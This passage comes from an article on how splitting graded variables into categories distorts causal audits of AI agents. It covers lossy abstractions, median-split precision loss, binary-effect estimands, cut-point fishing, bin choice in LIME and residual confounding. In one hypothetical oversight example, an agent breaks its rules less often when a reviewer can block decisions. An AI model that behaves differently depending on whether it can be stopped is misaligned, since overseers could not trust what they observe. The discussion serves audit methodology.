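They considered using the plan each customer would have bought anyway. This gives no answer for customers who would have bought the expensive plan. It also makes the result depend on whatever led each customer to a plan, which is usually unobserved and would become a new hidden confounder. Their random draw resembles the one Haghighat and Janzing use, but it also accounts for the variable's own causes, in this case the company.

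They prove that an algorithm given the complete detailed model can build a simple model that, under the random-draw interpretation, correctly answers every causal question in the simple vocabulary, including questions about what would have happened in a past case. Their other results concern what one can learn from data and a causal graph, since an auditor seldom has the complete model.

The graph itself has to change, because coarser states can break the independences it implies, as Haghighat and Janzing also noted. In the detailed graph, the company affects approval only through the plan. But among people whose plan is recorded only as "cheap", the company indicates which cheap plan they probably have, so the simple graph needs an extra arrow from company to approval. A reader might take this arrow to mean that the companies treat identical claims differently, which is false in this example.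 Xia and Bareinboim give rules for adding such arrows and for marking hidden confounding that merging states creates. They prove that the enlarged graph contains every necessary connection and no superfluous ones. Researchers can then use standard methods to determine which questions they can answer from the data.

They tested the rules on pictures of coloured digits, with each picture reduced to "light" or "dark". A model that used the original graph never learned the right answer, while one that used the enlarged graph became more accurate as the data increased. It was also more accurate than a model trained on the full pictures, which had to learn many more dimensions. This supports using coarse states when data are scarce. But 0.74 is of little use to a customer choosing between plan A and plan B, and the mathematics cannot recover the 90% and the 10% from data that record only "cheap".

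### Simplifying the images and keeping the cause

*Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) used this theory to save computation in an audit of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that turns random noise into a picture in 50 steps. The user sets a guidance scale, which controls how strongly the text prompt influences each step. Changing the scale can change how often the generator depicts men or women, so a fairness audit has to cover many settings, and each picture at each setting requires a full 50-step run.

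Rahman and colleagues replaced each intermediate picture with one number between 0 and 1, a second model's score for how masculine the person looks. They then trained a small model to predict how this score develops from the starting noise to the finished picture. They left the guidance scale as a number. The small model was meant to answer questions about settings it had never seen, and it could not have done so if they had recorded the scale as "low" or "high".

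The score leaves out some of the information in a picture. Fifteen steps into the process, the researchers paired pictures whose scores differed by less than 0.005. One step later, and in the finished pictures, many pairs had scores that were far apart. The score had evidently left out something that affected the outcome.

This loss was acceptable because the audit was meant to find only the distribution of final scores at each guidance setting. For that, the small model's output for a given starting score has to match the original model's average over all the starting noise with that score, but it doesn't have to be right for each picture. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that the small model might wrongly predict what would happen if someone altered a picture halfway through.

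The small model was trained on six guidance settings and tested on eight others, each with three prompts, for 24 combinations. It passed in 18 of them, meaning that its scores differed from the original's by no more than resampling the original's own scores could plausibly produce. This count is a rough guide, because the standard was stricter where the original's scores varied less. One combination for the librarian prompt failed with a distance of 0.014, while one for the lawyer prompt passed with 0.056. The small model was 19.4 times as fast as the original, taking 0.259 seconds per sample instead of 5.035.

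Rahman and colleagues then estimated the fairness gap, the distance between the average score and 0.5, at the worst guidance setting. They allowed a gap of up to 0.10. They tested the standard generator and a version with StayFair, a method meant to make its pictures more balanced.

| Prompt | Gap, standard | Gap, with StayFair | Verdict on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 0.367–0.468 | 0.162–0.263 | Violated |
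| Librarian | 0.405–0.506 | 0.338–0.439 | Violated |
| Scientist | 0.068–0.168 | 0.041–0.142 | Inconclusive |

These intervals cover the randomness of drawing 1,000 samples from the small model, but not the error from using it in place of the original. For the standard generator, that error hardly matters for the lawyer and the librarian, because the distances between the two models were at most 0.070 and the gaps are far above the limit. For the scientist, the distance reached 0.093, nearly the whole allowance, so an auditor who wants a firm verdict there should use the original generator.

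### Concepts with several parts

Severity and payment size each lie on one scale, but many governance concepts combine several. For example, "strong oversight" of an agent could mean that a person reviews every decision but cannot stop any, or that a person reviews a tenth of the decisions and can stop those.

In a hypothetical example, an agent breaks its rules in 24% of cases without strong oversight. If a person reviews every decision but can't block any, violations fall to 20%. If a person reviews a tenth of decisions and can block those, violations fall to 4%, perhaps because the agent behaves better when any decision might be blocked. The effect of strong oversight is then either 4 or 20 percentage points, and more data can't determine which is the true effect. An auditor who pools sites of both kinds gets an effect of 8 points if reviewers at three-quarters of the sites can't block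 decisions, and 16 points if only a quarter of the sites are like this.

Epidemiologists call this problem "multiple versions of treatment". It arises when a study records patients as having received the same treatment, but they received different things with different effects. The usual example is total cholesterol, generally credited to the philosophers Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines. Total cholesterol includes LDL, which people believe raises the risk of heart disease, and HDL, which they believe lowers it. Xia and Bareinboim use a simplified version in which each kind is either low (0) or high (1), and the total is their sum. A total of 1 can mean high LDL with low HDL, where the probability of heart disease is 0.9, or the opposite, where it is 0.1. The effect of setting the total to 1 is therefore undefined until we specify which kind is high.

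The total in this example has three levels, and adding more wouldn't help. Likewise, an auditor could score oversight from 0 to 10 and still give both arrangements a 6. The auditor can avoid this by recording two parts separately: the share of decisions reviewed and whether the reviewer can stop them. The two arrangements above differ in both parts, so comparing them doesn't show which part matters. To find out, the auditor also has to test full review with the power to stop decisions, and partial review without it.

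Combining parts is sometimes harmless. In Xia and Bareinboim's earlier *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2023), a food scientist replaces grams of carbohydrate, fat and protein with calories, using the formula 4C + 9F + 4P. Fifty grams of carbohydrate and fifty grams of protein therefore both count as 200 calories. This loses nothing relevant to body mass if food affects body mass only through calories, but it does lose relevant information if protein also has an effect of its own. Neither the formula nor the familiarity of the word "calories" is enough to establish which is true.

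Discrimination audits raise the same issue, with more disagreement about the parts. In a well-known American experiment, researchers sent out CVs with names that sounded either white or Black, and the white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks. Critics have argued that nobody can change race alone, because it is bound up with education, neighbourhood and much else. Mossé and colleagues reply that changing race always means changing some of these lower-level features, and that the auditor has to state which ones count. Others can then dispute that choice. Stating which arrangements the auditor counted would improve a report on oversight in the same way, because readers could see the list and disagree with it.

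An average over versions is sometimes the right quantity to estimate. If a regulator requires "strong oversight" and lets each company choose how to provide it, the effect of the rule depends on what companies choose. A study that samples those choices in realistic proportions estimates that effect, as long as the proportions hold. The estimate would be a poor guide for a single company deciding which kind of oversight to set up.

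### Whether an internal state is all-or-none

A concept variable can also be a state inside the system, such as whether the agent has registered a complaint as grave. Such a variable may literally have only two states, with the system switching directly from one to the other.

An average can't show whether two states are enough. Suppose an agent writes out reasoning that varies from run to run, then assigns a probability to referring the case. An auditor runs the same file 100 times and finds an average probability of 0.5. Every run may have produced a value near 0.5, or half may have produced 0.05 and the other half 0.95. Either way, the agent would refer the case about 50 times, so a yes-or-no record can't distinguish the two possibilities. The auditor needs a graded measurement from each run and has to look at how the measurements are distributed.

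Neuroscientists use this kind of test to study whether a faint sound enters awareness gradually or all at once. *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests*, a draft by van Rooyen (2026), examines what happens when researchers apply such a test to a language model. The language model gets a text with zero to eight clues about an unnamed concept, which take the place of a sound at different volumes. A simple classifier applied to the language model's internal activations at one layer provides the measurement. The test then compares two statistical models of these measurements. In the graded model, all measurements at a given number of clues come from a single distribution that shifts as clues are added. In the two-state model, they are a mixture of low and high responses, and extra clues make high responses more common.

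Each statistical model is fitted to part of the data and has to predict the rest. The score is

$$\Delta = \frac{H(P, Q_1) - H(P, Q_2)}{n}$$

P is the true distribution of the held-out measurements, Q₁ is the graded model's prediction, Q₂ is the two-state model's prediction, and n is the number of measurements. H is the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as a prediction gives less probability to the actual measurements. A positive Δ favours two states. For example, a Δ of 0.05 means that the two-state model typically gave each measurement about 5% more probability than the graded model did.

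The draft's main finding is that the models from the human study, used unchanged, can wrongly detect two states in graded data. They did so in 989 of 12,000 simulated datasets that were graded by construction. Of these errors, 651 came from the 1,000 datasets in which concepts differed most in how many clues they needed. With four clues, for example, some concepts were well above their thresholds and others well below, so pooling them produced two clusters even though each concept responded smoothly. An auditor who pools different complaints at severity 5 could make the same mistake.

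An adapted version that allows concepts to have different thresholds made no such error in the 12,000 datasets. It also correctly classified 599 of 600 datasets that did have two states, but these were all easy cases. Its uncertainty intervals were too narrow at six of the twelve graded settings, so van Rooyen concludes that the procedure can't yet support a confirmatory decision. All the error rates come from simulations, and no confirmatory data from a language model exist.

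A language model with fixed weights computes the same activations every time it reads the same input, so repeated readings give no variation to analyse. The planned study gets its variation from different texts with the same number of clues, but differences between those texts could again be mistaken for two states in the model. Repeated runs avoid this problem only if the system does something random before the measurement, as the agent with the written reasoning does.

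Even a clear two-state result would not justify recording severity as binary. Suppose the agent either registers a complaint as grave or doesn't, and does so in 10% of runs at severity 3, 50% at severity 5 and 90% at severity 8. Merging severities 5 and 8 would still hide a large difference in referral rates. The two-state model in the draft also allows the high response to grow stronger with more clues, so it doesn't rule out degrees within the high state.

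With access to the system's internals, an auditor can test a merger more directly. Geiger and colleagues describe interchange interventions, which run a model on one input while fixing some internal variables to the values they take on another. The auditor could run the agent on a complaint rated 6 and insert the internal representation of severity from an otherwise identical complaint rated 9. If the decisions stay the same over many swaps, the agent treats the two ratings alike. The hard part is locating the representation of severity, because the decisions will also stay the same if the auditor swaps the wrong activations.

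### A procedure for the auditor

1. Name the behaviour and the kind of claim. Decide whether the report will make claims about rates or about individual decisions, since individual decisions require the stricter condition.
2. List everything that each state would cover. If a label covers arrangements with different parts, record the parts as separate variables before thinking about cut-points.
3. Choose the largest difference within a state that the report could ignore, and write it down before running any tests.
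4. Set the variable to several values inside each state, including both ends and the values next to the cut-point, and keep the rest of each file the same. Look at the results for each office or group separately.
5. Merge the values if the intervals for all the differences lie inside the limit. If a difference is clearly outside it, try another cut-point on fresh files or keep more states. If an interval is too wide to tell, run more files or leave the values unmerged.
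6. If someone still requires a single figure for a lossy state, report how often each value or version occurred in the cases behind it.

If we tested the payments agent only at 12,000 and 18,000 euros, a "high" state that starts at 5,000 would look lossless. Adding a test at 5,500 would reveal the loss.

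## What happens when the cause is split in two

Suppose an auditor skips those tests and calls a complaint "severe" if its rating is 5 or more. Three constructed versions of the referral agent show how much difference in behaviour this label can hide. Agent A refers more cases with every step up in severity. Agent B has a behavioural threshold at 5 and otherwise ignores the rating. Agent C refers nearly every case rated 5 to 7, but fewer of those rated 8 and very few of those rated 9. The ten ratings are equally common, and nothing confounds the comparison. The upper rows of the table give each agent's response curve, and the last three give the effect of "severe" that an auditor would report.

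| Severity | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 6 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 7 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| **Effect, split at 5** | +0.50 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| **Effect, split at 8** | +0.50 | +0.31 | −0.06 |
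| **Effect, split at 5, ratings 3 to 6 only** | +0.20 | +0.50 | +0.70 |

With the split at 5, every agent refers 25% of the mild complaints and 75% of the severe ones, so the auditor would report an effect of 50 points for all three. For agent B this is a complete description, because both of its states are lossless. For agent A it leaves out a gradient among the severe complaints, where moving a complaint from 5 to 9 raises the referral rate by 40 points. For agent C it is misleading about the most severe cases, since moving a complaint from 7 to 9 cuts the referral rate from 95% to 15%.

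In cases rated 7 or higher, agent A breaks the company's referral policy 15% of the time, agent B 25% and agent C 38%. The three reports are identical, so they give a regulator no reason to look at agent C first. More complaints wouldn't help, because they would only make the auditor more certain of the same 50-point estimate.

### Other cut-points and other cases

Moving the cut-point to 8 separates the agents, but the results are hard to interpret. Agent C now seems to refer severe cases slightly less often than mild ones. Agent B's effect shrinks to 31 points because the "mild" group now includes three ratings at which it refers 75% of cases.

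Agent A's effect is still 50 points, and would be at any of the nine possible cut-points. When the ratings are equally common, the average severity on the two sides of a cut-point always differs by 5, and each step in severity adds 10 points. A steady gradient therefore produces the same effect at every cut-point, which an auditor who tried several might mistake for evidence of two distinct states. Agent B does have two states, and its measured effect differs at almost every cut-point, with a peak at the true threshold.

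The effect also depends on the case mix. If the agents receive only complaints rated 3 to 6, in equal numbers, agent A's effect at a cut-point of 5 drops from 50 points to 20. The average severity on the two sides now differs by only 2, so the effect is 2 × 10 points. Agent B still shows 50 points, and agent C shows 70, so agent C looks like the most cautious of the three. An auditor who tested agent A before and after a change in intake could easily conclude that an update had made it less sensitive to severity, even though the agent itself hadn't changed.

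Conversely, a company that tested agent A only on complaints rated 0, 1, 8 and 9 could report an effect of 80 points without changing the agent or the definition of "severe". *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables* (MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues, 2002) makes the same point about psychological studies. Even with a fixed cut-point, the "high" groups in two studies may differ considerably if they come from different populations. A median split adds another difference because the cut-point also changes with the sample.

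### How much precision a median split costs

A split also wastes data, even when there is no threshold or reversal to hide. Splitting a variable at its median is usually estimated to lose as much information as discarding 36% of the cases.

This follows from a short calculation. Let X be a graded cause with a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let the average of the behaviour Y rise in a straight line with X, and let D be 1 above the median and 0 below it. D is related to Y only through X, so the correlation between D and Y is the correlation between D and X multiplied by the correlation between X and Y. The values of X above the median have an average of √(2/π), or 0.798, and those below it have an average of −0.798. For an even split of a variable with a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between the split and the variable is half the gap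 between these averages, which is 0.798 again. Therefore

$$\rho(D, Y) = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\rho(X, Y) \approx 0.80\,\rho(X, Y)$$

The share of the variation in Y that the cause accounts for is the square of their correlation, so the split multiplies that share by 2/π, or about 0.64. The number of cases an auditor needs to detect a weak correlation is roughly proportional to one over its square. With the cause split, 100 cases therefore give about the same chance of detecting the correlation as 64 cases would without the split.

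Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, made this result widely known, but he traced the 0.798 to a textbook that Peters and Van Voorhis published in 1940. Before computers, researchers grouped their data into intervals to make correlations easier to calculate, and the textbook gave corrections for the resulting error. A median split is the extreme case, with two intervals. Cohen also gave the multiplier for other cut-points, h/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of cases on one side and h is the height of the normal curve at the cut-point.

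| Cut-point | Cases above it | Correlation multiplied by | Explained variation kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 50% | 0.80 | 64% |
| 0.5 standard deviations above | 31% | 0.76 | 58% |
| 1 standard deviation above | 16% | 0.66 | 44% |
| 1.5 standard deviations above | 7% | 0.52 | 27% |

The lower rows matter for audits because people often reserve words like "severe" for a small minority of cases. Cohen calculated that splitting a variable one standard deviation from the mean is equivalent to discarding about 55% of the sample.

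MacCallum and colleagues drew 50 cases from a simulated population with a correlation of 0.40 and found a statistically significant correlation of 0.30 in the sample (p = 0.03). After a median split, the correlation fell to 0.21 and was no longer significant (p = 0.15). In samples of this size from this population, the split lowers the probability of detecting the relation from 84% to 63%, the same as cutting the sample to 32 cases. An auditor can compensate for this loss by using more cases. Cohen calculates that, for a correlation of 0.30, 133 cases with the split give the same 80% chance of detection as 84 cases without it.

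Chance can make a correlation rise after a split, although some researchers defend the split as a conservative test that only strong effects survive. MacCallum and colleagues simulated 10,000 samples of 50 cases with a true correlation of 0.10, and the median split increased the correlation in 4,126 of them. With 300 cases and a true correlation of 0.50, this happened only twice. A stronger result after a split is therefore poor evidence that the split was right, especially in a small audit.

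Another defence is that the ratings are too rough to support more than "high" and "low". An auditor might say this about severity ratings from a judge model, a language model that labels or scores cases. MacCallum and colleagues tested the idea on simulated measurements with a reliability of 0.80, meaning that 80% of the variation was real and the rest was noise. After a median split, the reliability fell to between 0.50 and 0.60, depending on how they defined the true value. Noise still puts some cases on the wrong side of the split, and treating all the cases on one side as equal adds further error.

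### When the 36% figure is wrong

The calculation assumes a normal distribution, a linear relationship and a fairly weak correlation. If the ten ratings are equally common, as in the example of the three agents, splitting them in the middle gives a correlation of 0.87 with severity instead of 0.80. The loss for agent A is then about 24%.

For strong correlations the loss is larger. Gelman (2015), in *Gary McClelland agrees with me that dichotomizing continuous variable is a bad idea*, published comments from McClelland on this problem. With normal variables and a correlation of r, the share of the sample that a median split effectively keeps is

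$$\frac{2}{\pi} \cdot \frac{1 - r^2}{1 - \frac{2}{\pi} r^2}$$

A median split keeps the equivalent of 64% of the sample when the correlation r is close to 0, 57% when r is 0.5 and only 25% when r is 0.9. The loss grows because a strong cause leaves little noise around the line, and the split adds noise by ignoring differences within each half. If the length of the payments agent's justifications has a correlation of 0.9 with the size of the payment, an auditor who splits payments at the median wastes the equivalent of three-quarters of the sample. McClelland accepts that social scientists who must use groups for the sake of explanation should compare the two extremes rather than split at the median. He strongly advises against using even the extremes for industrial processes, where correlations are likely to be very high.

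When the effect follows a step, splitting the cause can raise the correlation instead of lowering it. Agent B's referrals have a correlation of 0.44 with the severity rating but 0.50 with the split at 5, so two states fit agent B better than a straight line does. Cohen concedes that step functions can produce this reversal, but calls such distributions uncommon in the behavioural and social sciences. An auditor of AI systems, however, should expect a step when a company has written a fixed limit into an agent's instructions, as with the agent that refers every payment above 10,000 euros.

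*Breaking up is Hard to Do* (2002) accepts a split when the relation is non-linear or the variable is highly skewed. MacCallum and colleagues, writing in the same year, seem to disagree about non-linear relations, objecting that a split would completely obscure them. Whether a split works depends on the curve, as agents B and C show. Both respond non-linearly, but the split at 5 describes one perfectly and hides that the other stops referring the gravest cases. An auditor has to see the curve before using non-linearity to justify a split, and by then has better ways to report the relation.

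MacCallum and colleagues allow a split in rare cases, such as when a large share of the values are zero. Their example is the number of cigarettes people smoke per day, which can be split into smokers and non-smokers. Human oversight may be distributed in the same way, if most sites have no review and the share of decisions reviewed varies among the rest. It is then reasonable to split sites into those with any review and those with none, though this drops the difference between reviewing 1% of decisions and reviewing all of them.

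Uneven measurement error is another exception. *Asymmetrical reliability of the Alda score favours a dichotomous representation of lithium responsiveness* examines a scale for how well patients respond to lithium. In simulated data where the ratings were reliable at only one end of the scale, a split near that end detected associations more often than a median split or the full scale did. An auditor could check for uneven error by having several people rate the same files and seeing whether they agree about, for example, trivial complaints but not grave ones.

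### Reading the split as two policies

The most developed defence of a binary effect concerns what the number means rather than these objections about noise. In *Bridging Binarization*, Lee, Hubbard and Schuler (2026) prove that the number is the answer to a precise causal question about the original graded variable.

Let A be the graded cause, W the confounders and T the split, with T = 1 on one side of the cut-point and T = 0 on the other. The binary effect is

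$$\psi = E\big[E[Y \mid T = 1, W]\big] - E\big[E[Y \mid T = 0, W]\big] = E[Y_{\tilde{A}_1}] - E[Y_{\tilde{A}_0}]$$

The middle expression is what analysts ordinarily estimate: the average behaviour on each side within each group of comparable cases, averaged over all the groups. On the right, Ã₁ and Ã₀ are the values that cases would have under two imaginary policies. The first policy gives every case a value from the upper side, and the second gives every case a value from the lower side. Each policy draws these values in the proportions in which they already occur among comparable cases:

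$$P(\tilde{A}_1 = a \mid W) = \frac{P(A = a \mid W)}{P(T = 1 \mid W)} \quad \text{for values } a \text{ on the upper side}$$

Lee and colleagues call this preserving relative self-selection. In their example, a quarter of a population has exposure 1, a quarter has exposure 2 and half has exposure 3. If a policy outlaws exposure 1, a third of the population has exposure 2 and two-thirds have exposure 3, because 3 was twice as common as 2 before the policy. The rule is close to the random draw that Xia and Bareinboim use for lossy states.

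The causal reading requires two standard assumptions. First, every group of comparable cases must have some chance of being on either side of the cut-point. This fails if one office never sends a complaint rated 5 or higher. Second, once we hold W fixed, the value of A must be unrelated to how a case would have turned out at any given value of A, so there can be no unmeasured confounders.

This is a good answer to the objection that "severe" lumps several treatments together and therefore has no defined effect, because the two policies specify exactly how often each rating occurs. The defence doesn't assume that all severe complaints have the same effect, since the estimand is defined as an average. An auditor whose logs contain only a "severe" flag can still use this approach, because the estimate needs only T, W and Y. Lee and colleagues gave standard estimators only the yes-or-no variable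 in a simulation where the outcome rose roughly with the cube of the exposure. With 500 cases, the estimates averaged 202.3, against a true value of 201.8.

For agents A, B and C, 50 points is thus the correct effect of making every complaint severe rather than mild, with the ratings within each category kept in their current proportions. It is unclear who would need this comparison. No company can adopt a policy that makes trivial complaints grave. An auditor could rewrite test files to make every complaint severe or every complaint mild, but would then have the referral rate at each rating and would not need to average the rates.

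The defence suits causes that people control, such as oversight. Another constructed example has five equal-sized groups of sites. The more decisions a site's staff review, the less often its agent breaks the rules.

| Share of decisions reviewed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of rule-breaking | 20% | 16% | 12% | 8% | 4% |

Suppose a regulator is considering requiring every site to review at least half of its decisions. The average rate of rule-breaking is 8% at sites that already do this and 18% at the others, so the binary effect is a reduction of 10 percentage points. But the average across all sites today is 12%, so even if every site became like those that already comply, the rate would fall by only 4 points. Lee and colleagues recommend reporting this comparison with the present, which needs no extra data, instead of the usual binary effect.

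A four-point reduction may still be an overestimate. Sites that now review 10% or 30% of decisions have no reason to exceed the legal minimum, so they would probably move to exactly 50%, and the sites already above it would stay where they are. The average would then be 9.6%, a reduction of only 2.4 points. Lee and colleagues describe the same problem with a fine for households that use too much energy, where households above the limit would cut their use to just below it, which breaks the assumption about proportions. Lee and colleagues admit that nobody can test this assumption before the policy takes effect.

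It holds for some policies. If the company closed every site that reviews less than half of its decisions and divided that work equally among the three remaining groups, the figure of 4 points would be correct. An auditor should therefore ask how people would respond to a rule, and use the binary effect only if their response would resemble this redistribution.

Lee and colleagues' own application shows how much the two comparisons can differ. A Californian law creates buffer zones of about one kilometre between homes and oil or gas wells. Using births from 2007 to 2015, they estimated that the probability of low birth weight would be 0.205 percentage points higher with all wells outside the zone than with all wells inside it, but only 0.008 points higher than in the actual situation. The second difference is probably smaller because few of the families lived so close to a well. Both estimates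 have large standard errors and are in the opposite direction to what the law intends, and Lee and colleagues treat them as an illustration. They also point out that removing nearby wells would increase the distance to the nearest well for other households, so the proportions beyond one kilometre would change.

### Choosing the cut-point after seeing the results

So far, the auditor has chosen the cut-point before seeing the data. An auditor who sees the results first can choose from nine cut-points on the severity scale. For agent C, the effect ranges from +50 points at a cut-point of 5 to −39 points at a cut-point of 9, which counts only the highest rating as "severe". The company could honestly report the first figure, and a critic could honestly report the second.

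Searching for a good cut-point also makes the auditor more likely to find an effect that doesn't exist. Suppose an agent ignores severity, and the auditor tests all nine cut-points at the usual 5% level. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%. The true chance is lower because the tests share the same cases, but it is still well above 5%. A continuous variable such as file length has many more possible cut-points. Biostatisticians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center warn that when an analyst picks the cut-point with the smallest p-value and that value is 0.05, the real rate of false alarms can easily exceed 50%.

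Cut-points found this way rarely recur in other studies. The same biostatisticians cite a review of breast cancer research that found 19 different cut-points for the S-phase fraction, a measure of how many tumour cells are copying their DNA. This made the studies very hard to compare. If each AI auditor chose the "best" cut-point for severity, two reports on the same agent could disagree simply because their samples differed.

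### Bins that reverse an explanation

A company that wants a particular answer can also exploit the bins inside an explanation tool. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI*, studied tools such as LIME, which explains one decision of a complex model by fitting a simple model to its behaviour. For data in tables, LIME divides each numerical variable into bins. It then records a concept as present if a case falls in the same bin as the case being explained, and as absent otherwise. The absent state therefore combines values below that bin with values above it.

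For Agent C, the choice of bin can reverse the explanation of how a rating affected a decision. Suppose someone wants to know whether a complaint's rating of 8 counted for or against referral. If the top bin covers ratings 8 and 9, the agent refers 45% of the complaints in that bin and 51% of the others, so the explanation is that the rating counted slightly against referral. If the bin instead covers 5 to 8, the agent refers 90% of the complaints in it and 23% of the others, so the explanation is that the same rating counted strongly in favour.

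Changing the sample can also reverse the effect. If the bin still covers ratings 8 and 9 but contains nine complaints rated 8 for every one rated 9, and the other ratings stay as they were, the agent refers 69% of the complaints in the bin. The slight effect against referral becomes an effect of 18 points in favour. Sokol and Flach show that, for linear models, the reported influence of a binary concept depends only on how many cases fall in certain groups of bins and on the average prediction in those groups. Anyone who controls the bins or the sample can therefore change the explanation, and sometimes reverse it, without changing the system.

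As a remedy, Sokol and Flach propose choosing bins based on the model's predictions, so that each bin contains cases with similar predictions. Decision trees do this automatically. On a set of house prices, a tree with 80 regions grouped similar prices better than a grid of quartiles with 441 regions. Part of this advantage was guaranteed, because Sokol and Flach scored the trees on the same data they had used to fit them, and they had used the prices to build the trees but not the grid.

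The Vanderbilt biostatisticians warn that choosing categories with the outcome in view biases the estimated effects. An auditor can follow the proposal and avoid this bias by using one batch of complaints to find where the agent's behaviour changes and choose the bins, then a separate batch to measure the size of the change. An auditor with access to the referral agent can usually run it on new files the same day, whereas cancer researchers may wait years for a second batch of patients.

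## What happens when confounders and mediators are split in two

Splitting a cause in two can hide or blur its effect. An auditor who splits a confounder or mediator in two and adjusts for the binary version can find an effect that does not exist, even after measuring the cause and the behaviour perfectly.

### A confounder that stays partly in place

In a constructed example, an auditor suspects that the referral agent prefers to refer long files. In fact the agent ignores length. Graver complaints produce longer files, and the agent gives graver complaints a higher referral score. Let Z be severity, T the length of the file and Y the referral score, all in standardised units:

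$$T = Z + e_1, \qquad Y = Z + e_2$$

Z and the two noise terms are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

The slope of a regression of Y on T is their covariance divided by the variance of T. T and Y share only Z, so their covariance is 1. The variance of T is 2, so the unadjusted slope is 0.50. If the auditor adjusts for Z itself, the slope is 0, which is correct. If the auditor instead splits Z at the median into "severe" and "not severe" and adjusts for that, the slope is 0.27.

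This false effect comes from the severity that still varies inside each half. As in the calculation for a split cause, a median split captures 2/π, or 64%, of the variance of Z and leaves the other 36%. Inside each half, T and Y still have a covariance of 0.36, and T has a variance of 1.36:

$$\text{slope} = \frac{1 - 2/\pi}{(1 - 2/\pi) + 1} = \frac{0.363}{1.363} \approx 0.27$$

Epidemiologists call this residual confounding. The auditor would report that the agent refers longer files more readily "among equally severe complaints", but complaints in the severe half still vary in severity, and the more severe ones tend to have longer files. With 1,000 cases, the 95% interval runs from about 0.21 to 0.33, and more cases would narrow it without removing the bias.

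The split helps even less if the supposed cause follows the confounder closely. If the noise in file length has a variance of 0.1 instead of 1, the slope is 0.91 before adjusting for the split and 0.78 afterwards.

In the first example, adjusting for a crude version of severity moved the slope from 0.50 to 0.27, so an auditor should suspect that a better version would move it further. An auditor who can run the agent on new files can avoid this problem more easily by lengthening some files without changing their severity, so residual confounding is mainly a problem for audits that rely on logs.

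### A direct effect that does not exist

Splitting a mediator causes a similar error, but the false claim is usually more serious. Suppose a lender's model gives each applicant a risk score Y based only on the applicant's debt M. People in deprived neighbourhoods have more debt, and X measures deprivation. In another constructed example with independent standard normal noise,

$$M = X + e_1, \qquad Y = M + e_2$$

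One unit of neighbourhood deprivation raises the risk score by 1, entirely through debt. To find out whether the model also uses the neighbourhood directly, an auditor adjusts for debt and measures the remaining effect. This effect is 0 when debt is treated as a number, but 0.53 when debt is split at zero into "high" and "low".

The calculation is much the same as before. M has a variance of 2, and 36% of it, or 0.73, remains within each half. X rises by 0.5 on average for each unit of M, so the covariance of X and Y within a half is 0.5 × 0.73 = 0.36. The variance of X within a half is 0.25 × 0.73 + 0.5 = 0.68, where the added 0.5 is the variance of X that is unrelated to M. The slope of Y on X is therefore 0.36/0.68 = 0.53.

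The auditor would conclude that just over half of the effect does not pass through debt, and might accuse the lender of using postcodes. The lender could search the model for a postcode or a proxy for one, and would find neither.

The same thing happens when the cause really has two states. Suppose debt averages 0 in group A and 1 in group B, with a standard deviation of 1 in both, and the risk score is again debt plus noise. The auditor calls debts above 0.5 "high".

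| Debt category | Average debt, group A | Average debt, group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | −0.51 | −0.14 | 0.37 |
| High | 1.14 | 1.51 | 0.37 |

The model has no access to the applicant's group, but its risk scores differ between groups by 0.37 both among applicants with low debt and among those with high debt. Because the gap is the same in both categories, it would look well established that the model uses the group directly.

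Using more categories reduces these errors. The table below gives the false effects in the file-length and deprivation examples when the auditor divides severity or debt into equally common categories.

| Categories | Variance left inside them | False effect of file length | False direct effect of deprivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36% | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 21% | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 14% | 0.12 | 0.24 |
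| 5 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Five categories are much better than two, but in a large audit even an effect of 0.09 can be statistically significant. The review *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research* lists as a misperception the belief that continuous variables cut into several categories are still well controlled.

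Leaving a variable as measured can also fail to remove confounding. The main drawback, according to the recommendations in *Statistical Analysis in the German National Cohort (NAKO)*, is that analysts then generally assume a straight-line relation. If very mild and very grave complaints both produced long files and high referral scores, adjusting for severity with a straight line could remove none of the confounding, while using three or more categories would remove some of it. The auditor needs to keep the original values and fit a flexible curve to them.

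### Two split variables that seem to interact

Two causes interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Thoresen (2019), in *Spurious interaction as a result of categorization*, shows that splitting each of two correlated variables in two can make an interaction appear where there is none, and interprets this as a problem of measurement error.

Suppose the referral score is simply the severity of the complaint plus the vulnerability of the complainant. Both are standard normal, with a correlation of 0.5. The auditor records each as "high" if it is more than one standard deviation above its mean, and compares the average scores:

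| | Not vulnerable | Vulnerable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not severe | −0.70 | 1.65 | 2.35 |
| Severe | 1.65 | 3.27 | 1.63 |

The agent adds the same amount for each unit of vulnerability in every case, but the split makes it look as if the agent pays less attention to vulnerability when the complaint is severe, which would be worrying. "Not severe" covers 84% of complaints and a wide range of severities, so the vulnerable people in that row also have more severe complaints than the others, by 0.54 on average, compared with only 0.18 in the "severe" row. The average gap in vulnerability is also wider in the "not severe" row.

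In this example, the interaction disappears if the auditor splits both variables at the median or if the variables are uncorrelated. But severity and vulnerability are probably correlated in real complaints, and labels such as "severe" rarely apply to half of all cases.

### False edges in a learned graph

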